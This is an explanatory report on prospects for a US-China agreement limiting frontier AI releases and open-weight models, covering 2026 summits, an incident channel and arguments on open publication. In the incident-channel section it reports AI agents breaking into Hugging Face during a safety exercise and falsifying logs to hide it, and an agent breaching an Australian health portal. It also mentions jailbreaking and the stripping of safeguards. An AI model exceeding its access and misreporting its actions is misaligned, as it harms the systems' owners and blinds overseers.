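# Could the United States and China agree on limits to frontier AI releases and open-weight models?

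## What release, open weights and an agreement mean

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chinese companies have published many of theirs for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs without letting customers download them. In 2026, models from both countries became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made it more important whether the two governments could agree on rules for releasing the strongest models. The effect of such rules would depend on what counts as a release and how firmly the governments commit to them, and people in both countries use some of the central terms loosely.

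A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service or a licensed host's. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for download. "Release" covers both cases, because people outside the company can use the model either way. A company's use of its own unreleased model is called internal deployment.

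### From training to published weights

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), is a convenient example because it went from announcement to published weights in two weeks of August 2026. According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*, the company further trained the base model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and the model's skill at attacking software grew faster during this training than the company had expected. The model has 753 billion parameters. During training, only the developer can use or alter a model, so there is no outside access to withdraw.

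Internal deployment changes none of that, except that the developer's staff now use the model for work, which may include writing code or helping to build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that competition may lead them to release less. In a small example of AI helping to make AI, Z.ai had AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) build some of the simulated workspaces in which it trained GLM-5.3, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

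On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that opened the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to selected partners and verified users. Partners on such terms can use the model but have no copy of it, so they cannot alter the weights, and the developer can end any partner's access. Some models are available only on restricted terms like these. The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to a select group of American organisations (Shen, South China Morning Post, 2026). In November Mythos Preview had still not been generally released, according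 to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

The rest of GLM-5.3 was sold as a hosted service before the weights came out. Customers could subscribe, from $18 a month, or connect their own software through an API, an interface that sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release, from fully closed, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open. She points out that a company offering API access can track what users do and limit how much they use the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it a little further for their own purposes, but only in the ways the service allows.

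A developer can end hosted access to a model at any time, and a government can force it to do so. Shivam (2026) recounts in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to its model Claude Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, and that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 a day after the directive. A similar order could not have taken GLM-5.2 away from people who had downloaded it.

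Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). Anyone could then download the model, run it without Z.ai's knowledge and train it further to change what it does. Its Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in one month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantisations, which are smaller copies that store each number less precisely.

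Running the model is harder than downloading it. Cornelißen puts the full file at 1,508 gigabytes and the most compressed version, which loses a good deal of quality, at 217 gigabytes. A version of middling quality would only just load on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. So for now, "anyone" means companies, universities, states and well-funded criminals, plus whoever rents the model from a firm that hosts it.

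### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that regrets a hosted release can switch the model off. If it regrets publishing weights, it can delete the download page, but copies on other people's machines will still work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never reverse that release. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, a company with strong commercial reasons to favour open weights.

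The developer also cannot see who is using the model, detect a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. If it fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install the new version. Filters on the developer's servers do not cover copies run elsewhere. The model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove such safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards unintentionally.

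Developers have some partial substitutes for control, including licence terms. GLM-5.3's licence requires a company that sells access to AI models to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in twelve months. This will bind a large cloud provider but do little to stop a criminal. Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, removed cybersecurity data from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems in a hard security test, somewhat fewer than the 90.5 per cent solved by a version without the restriction.

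Weights can also leak before their developer plans to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

People in other countries can download published weights as easily as any other file, and an American ban on publishing American weights would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries have a shared interest in managing.

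### Open weights and open source

Companies and officials often call open-weight models "open source", but that term implies more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Decoder reported that Meta's Llama models did not meet the definition when it came out, because Meta kept the training data private and placed restrictions on the models.

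GLM-5.3 also falls short, if only because of the security review in its licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short because a company that sells it as a service and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. The weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash are under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost anything, but the data and code are still missing.

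Chinese usage barely distinguishes open source from open weights. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, says that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights. When Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for the world to "encourage open source and openness", some observers thought he was endorsing the publication of weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees. He traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, where it meant sharing technology in general, and notes that Xi's next point was about security and control.

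In a joint text, a rule on "open source" models would cover almost none of the important Chinese models under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but all of them as People's Daily uses the term. The rule would need the term "open-weight" instead, because releasing the weights is irreversible whatever else the developer publishes.

### The developers

The most important American developers for this question are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through services, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes, and Google does the same with its Gemini models. OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models. OpenAI has published its first since 2019, and Google's were downloaded 418 million times on Hugging Face in six months, according to a figure cited in Zhang (2026), *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*,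 in the Chinese state-run Global Times. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have usually published their best models. This put open weights three to six months behind the frontier, according to a September 2026 estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But on 16 November Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without the weights and promised only smaller versions for download, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Meta is an exception among the American developers, having built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models. Mistral AI also publishes weights and has joined a coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia to build open frontier models, but because it is French, a rule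 between Washington and Beijing would not bind it.

### What a rule can govern, and how firmly

A rule on training restricts which models a company may build, or sets requirements it must meet while building them. It might apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It also covers models that are never released. A release rule governs whether, when or after what tests outsiders get access to a model, but lets the company train any model and use it internally. It can cover both hosted services and downloads. A rule on publishing weights is narrower because it doesn't cover hosted services.

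The two governments have so far intervened at different points. The American order on Fable 5 concerned a hosted service. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would leave hosted services unrestricted but might require a licence before the weights of the strongest models go abroad. Neither measure covers internal use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. A developer could therefore obey a strict release rule while training and using far stronger models in-house. A rule that covered only the publication of weights would be the narrowest, but its breaches would be the easiest to notice, because anyone can see a file on Hugging Face and the public can't see a training run in a data centre.

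How binding a commitment is and what it covers are separate questions. Suppose both governments wanted all their developers to do what Z.ai did in August, and pause for security tests before publishing the weights of a model with strong cyber skills. Each government could order its own developers to pause, for its own reasons, without any agreement between the two. These would be parallel national policies, and either government could drop its policy the next day without breaking a promise to the other.

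A political declaration would add a joint statement that developers should run such tests. It would have no legal force, and a government that ignored it would face embarrassment at most. Declarations are easier to agree on than other commitments, partly because they don't have to specify which models and tests they cover.

Under a reciprocal rule, each government imposes the pause on its own developers for as long as the other does the same. The wording has to be exact so that each side can tell whether the other is complying. The rule need not be a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons from the field, without a treaty or inspections.

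A binding treaty would make the pause an obligation under international law. Most arms treaties are also reciprocal, so "reciprocal rule" here means only a conditional bargain that stops short of a treaty. A treaty is harder to adopt because the US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to it. Countries can still leave a treaty, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from its 1987 agreement with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles.

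If a developer published a model's weights in breach of any of these arrangements, neither government could undo the release, and they could bargain only over the next model. By contrast, a government that redeploys missiles in breach of an arms control agreement can withdraw them after the other side protests.

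## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit the release of any model. Everything on the record is a political declaration or a promise to communicate, not a reciprocal rule. Neither government mentioned open weights in the AI outcomes it published from the year's summits. The only mention of release is a remark by the US Treasury Secretary, who said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before releasing them.

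### Geneva, Lima and Busan

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. A senior National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania represented Beijing. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, Washington stressed that it had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing emphasized its objections to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

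That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is a political declaration about how states use AI in their own arsenals and doesn't affect what companies release. Before the September 2026 talks, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel lapsed after the US presidency changed hands in January 2025.

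Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce. They announced no agreement on AI, though China's account of the meeting listed AI among several fields in which the two countries could cooperate.

### The Beijing summit

AI returned to the agenda in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos and its skill at cyberattacks. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such a protocol could have covered open-weight models, but Bessent was describing a plan, and the protocol is not among the AI outcomes the two governments published in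 September. Bessent also said he doubted there would be any AI discussions with China if China were leading the race (Lawder, 2026).

Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society. Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments had still announced few details as of July.

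### The September talks and the Washington summit

The two governments next discussed AI within their trade negotiations, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. Neither government has published what the two teams told each other.

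Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments put the AI outcomes in writing. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and its AI passage appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is Xinhua's list of eight outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

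| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

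The two texts match on substance, which makes the dialogue and the channel the best-attested AI commitments of 2026. The difference in names is smaller than it looks, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, whereas researchers usually reserve it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

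The commitments are light, since either government could attend every session of the dialogue and exchange views on risks without changing what its developers may do. At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit was useful mainly because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

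### The remark about testing before release

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times quoted the sentence, as did the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

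Bessent said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel, but he only expected the exchange on testing. China's list of September outcomes does not mention testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's later account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing has therefore not publicly confirmed the exchange.

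Even if the exchange takes place, it will cover only testing methods. Officials might compare how they measure a model's ability to break into a computer network, or how they check whether its safeguards work. No developer would have to run the tests, and a developer whose model did badly could release it anyway. Bessent did not define "release." If the word covers publishing a model's weights, the exchange would matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back published weights after a bad test result.

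Both governments have something to contribute to such an exchange, but the American side would have to withhold a good deal. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and security agencies test its cyber capabilities. Asia Society explains that the benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified because it could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. A Chinese official would most want to see that benchmark, because it marks the point at which Washington starts to worry about a model.

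China has published more of its approach. Its Cyberspace Administration requires developers to provide security assessments before they offer generative AI services. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued version 2.0 of an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which grades risks and covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, as well as loss of control over AI. Asia Society considers the framework a natural starting point for technical talks.

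Weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to begin with, as neither government wants third parties to acquire them. Cyber tests are harder to share, because American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure and of distilling American models (training its own models on their outputs), and a good test of hacking skill is also a guide to hacking. Yet the cyber skills of the 2026 models led the two governments to start talking. Access to models is another obstacle. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without examining it, and people in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for American technology.

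Some of the American arguments for talking will not have reassured Beijing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. She suggested, in remarks Chow reported, that it also helps Americans understand and perhaps exploit China's vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who had read this would hesitate to describe how Chinese models fail their tests.

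### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people must watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes, the Foreign Ministry's account also says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

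It is unclear how much Trump ruled out. He may have meant only rules made by many countries together, since a bilateral rule on dangerous releases is not "globalist". But the second half of his phrase covers any rule that restrains developers, whoever makes it. He sounded more open after the trip. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes him as telling Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and as announcing "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details. Without a text or a matching Chinese account, these remarks are weak evidence of an agreement.

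The most specific claim about the Shenzhen talks came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage of Xinhua's account in which Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control in general, without mentioning the military. That passage is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it.

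Bessent also worded the commitment in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version, but it could satisfy the second if a general had ordered the operation. The difference matters because the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that, as of late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Like the Lima statement, the understanding covers military uses of AI and does not limit what companies release.

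Both September texts promised an exchange in November, but whether it took place depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times read the American wording as a reference to the Trump-Xi meeting, in which case the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered Iran and farm trade. If the governments meant a session between officials, none had become public by 25 November. By contrast, the meetings of the trade bodies have been public. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They had already confirmed that date in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication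 channel' for AI incidents*.

### How the incident channel would work

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, but on 10 November Bessent said it was still under construction. Berkowitz pointed out that neither side has said which incidents would call for its use or what a warning would contain. Experts outlined to VOA how it might work.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers during a long task. The company would have to notice and tell the Chinese government, so Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make big AI companies report serious incidents. Officials in Beijing would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Washington, using a threshold the two governments would have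 set in advance. Technical staff would handle the message, because the Americans would need to know what the agent was doing and how to shut it out. If the agent had got into critical infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear weapons, the news should quickly reach both leaders, according to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution.

The threshold will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Triolo suggests a low one, which an agent would cross by gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to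 tell Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, since the break-in harmed nobody physically and did not shut down anything like a hospital. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there, and neither threshold clearly covers damage in a third country.

Governments also have reasons to withhold warnings, because warning a rival reveals that a domestic company has lost control of a system, and perhaps what the system can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival in times of tension to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

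Open-weight models make the first step much harder because their developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies and so have nothing to report. An American hospital attacked with a copy of a Chinese model would learn of the attack before Beijing did. The channel could still help the two governments establish that neither had ordered it, but would not stop developers from publishing the weights.

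### Why the agencies matter

A channel also needs a body in each country that understands the messages and can act on them. Asia Society argues that neither country has one. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the experts who can test frontier models have little power, and the people with power lack their skills.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in the job over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is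 an awkward partner in talks with China. Bessent, who leads the American side, has the president's trust, but his staff is small and his department has rarely dealt with AI.

China's expertise is spread even more widely. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but has neither the technical capacity nor the rank to direct the agencies that regulate AI. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. If the channel needs a named technical office on each side, Beijing would have to choose one of these institutes or create a new body.

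Asia Society blames the failure of the Geneva talks mainly on the people who ran them, generalist diplomats and security officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The September session may have a similar problem. He Lifeng and Bessent are much closer to their leaders than the Geneva delegates were, but they are trade and finance officials, and neither runs a body that tests AI. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years to produce a working arrangement, which it thinks would combine technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures.

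Others attribute the agreement's limits to rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and the events of 2026 suggest that these explain the lack of limits on releases better than weak agencies do. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June without a settled testing system, whereas in Shenzhen Trump objected to restraint itself. Weak agencies are a greater threat to what the governments have already agreed. Without technical staff and a reporting duty in both countries, the incident channel would have nobody qualified to respond.

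## The arguments against an agreement on model release

Two groups have reasons to oppose a joint rule on releasing AI models. One wants to protect the American lead over China, and its best-known member is Treasury Secretary Bessent. The other wants developers to stay free to publish weights, and it includes researchers, Meta and other American companies, and Chinese officials. The groups also disagree with each other, because some members of the first want to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Neither government has published a proposal for a joint release rule, so most of these people were objecting to related measures, such as a pause in AI development or an American ban on Chinese models.

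### The American lead as a defence

Bessent thinks that American safety depends on having better AI than China. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. In November, after the Shenzhen meeting, he called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported. Combined with what other sceptics have said, this makes a case against an agreement with four premises:

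1. The United States has better models than China.
2. Better models are the best protection against an opponent's models.
3. An agreement would bind the United States, which would obey it, but not China.
4. Talks would help China catch up.

Bessent has called America "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI, as Semafor's *Debatable* noted in May. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the lead might last. He argues that more computing power produces more capable models and that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

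The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month suggested that the American lead was small. It scored 1,679 points in a ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites and apps, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631, according to Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. The American AI scholar Gary Marcus called the model "largely on a par with the best American models". One coding ranking doesn't show that China has caught up in general, and the September estimate still put open-weight models three to six months behind. The United States is therefore probably months ahead, and Bessent's argument depends on how much protection that lead can give.

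A lead of a few months could help a fair amount in cybersecurity, because a defender with the stronger model can find and fix flaws in its own software before the attacker has a model good enough to find them. The same lead would be little help in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence takes years even in the best case, as it did when the United States rushed to develop Covid vaccines.

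The lead also doesn't protect Americans from American models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that an open-weight model from Z.ai helped contain them.

Bessent could reply that he is mainly worried about rivalry between states, in which relative strength matters more than accidents do. Amodei shares this worry and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. But a release rule wouldn't cover such a model, and it would leave American companies free to train stronger ones and supply them to the Pentagon. The need for a lead is therefore a much better argument against limits on training than against limits on release. It has some force against a rule that delayed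 hosted services, because developers need the revenue to pay for their next models, but very little against a rule on publishing weights, since the strongest American models are already closed.

The worry about compliance applies to any rule. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner". Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the American side took the talks seriously, while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He thinks Beijing may now see American caution as an opening, and keep selling its models around the world while the United States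 worries about the dangers.

That is one delegate's account of a closed meeting, and Center himself thinks some things have changed. He says more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, and the growth in research is weak evidence that companies would obey a rule that cost them money.

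A better answer to the worry is that Washington would quickly notice if a Chinese company published forbidden weights, and could then lift its own restrictions. But the weights would stay in circulation, and the United States would have lost whatever its developers gave up in the meantime. Beijing is suspicious too. According to The Korea Times, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that Washington could use safety talks to contain China's technological rise.

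Blumenthal also fears that talks would lead to the theft of intellectual property. On 8 September three American security agencies said that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had "extracted billions of tokens" (units of text or other data) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government may have known, according to The Straits Times. The companies allegedly did this by sending the models millions of requests, which refusing to talk would not stop. Talks also don't oblige anyone to share a model. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, Semafor notes, and Washington still started the new dialogue. Jeannette Chu's point that Washington also learns from the talks, which Chow reported, is another argument against this fear. The fear of helping China is more reasonable for an exchange of detailed cyber tests than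 for talks in general.

### Why Bessent talks to Beijing, and how far McGuire thinks talks can go

Bessent has led the American side of the dialogue while warning of disaster if China wins. He sees no contradiction because, as he told CNBC in May, he thinks the American lead makes Beijing willing to discuss guardrails (Lawder). In the November speech in which he raised the exchange on testing, he also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times).

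He also defended the understanding on military AI by saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". This suggests he could accept commitments that he thinks don't slow American companies down, such as keeping a human involved in major military operations, but not a rule that delayed their releases. He might accept a rule against publishing dangerous weights, though he hasn't said so.

Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He points to an American lead small enough that China can hope to close it. A limit on AI would take away part of the American advantage and might keep China in second place, so each country has a reason to refuse. McGuire doesn't reject dialogue, which he thinks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA.

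Others are more hopeful. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, agree that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two governments have plenty to discuss. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The Korea Times questions how much China drives the race at all, since American AI companies seem to face the most pressure from one another. If so, competition with China is a weaker excuse for refusing limits, but an agreement with China would also do less to slow those companies.

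McGuire's argument is strongest against limits on how capable models may become. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals needn't affect which country leads, and Xiao thinks misuse by such non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. But Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing weights, so Beijing would not regard a rule on weights as a purely technical safety measure. McGuire's doubts are therefore partly justified even for a narrow rule.

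### The case for open publication

When Washington discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, much of the American technology industry objected. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter also signed by Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and many smaller companies. The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It adds that these users can keep their data on their own computers and avoid being locked in to the model's developer.

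Much of the saving comes from competition between hosts. Any company with enough servers can host an open-weight model, which pushes the price towards the bare cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Many American start-ups already benefit. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) points to coding and legal companies that build on open models, including Chinese ones.

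Most of these benefits don't require publishing dangerous models. Amodei, who did not sign the letter, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and a release rule with a high enough threshold would not restrict them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, fears that officials would not keep the threshold high enough. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he predicted that Washington would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. He expected developers to reach that level within six months. He argued that officials would then raise the limit more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because the companies behind them have better lobbyists.

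Lambert argues that a fixed threshold would hurt even people who are happy with today's models, because their products depend on the next open model being better. He has a point, since Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with a stronger model within about two months, and a fixed threshold would soon cover models that most developers consider ordinary. But his objection applies to a threshold that isn't kept up to date, and the two governments could agree to review theirs regularly.

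Defenders of open weights also believe openness makes AI more secure. The letter's signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and study attacks. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. Lambert adds that closed services are less secure than their developers suggest. Members of an online chat group gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it to a few testers. The help that Z.ai's model gave Hugging Face is probably the best example for this side, because it came during a real attack.

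The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Lambert and Xu quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Programmers can find and correct a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a dangerous skill by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model. Outsiders can test the model and retrain their own copy, but that doesn't repair anyone else's. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent testers have found Chinese open-weight models far easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than American models. Testing exposed this weakness, but publishing the models hadn't removed it.

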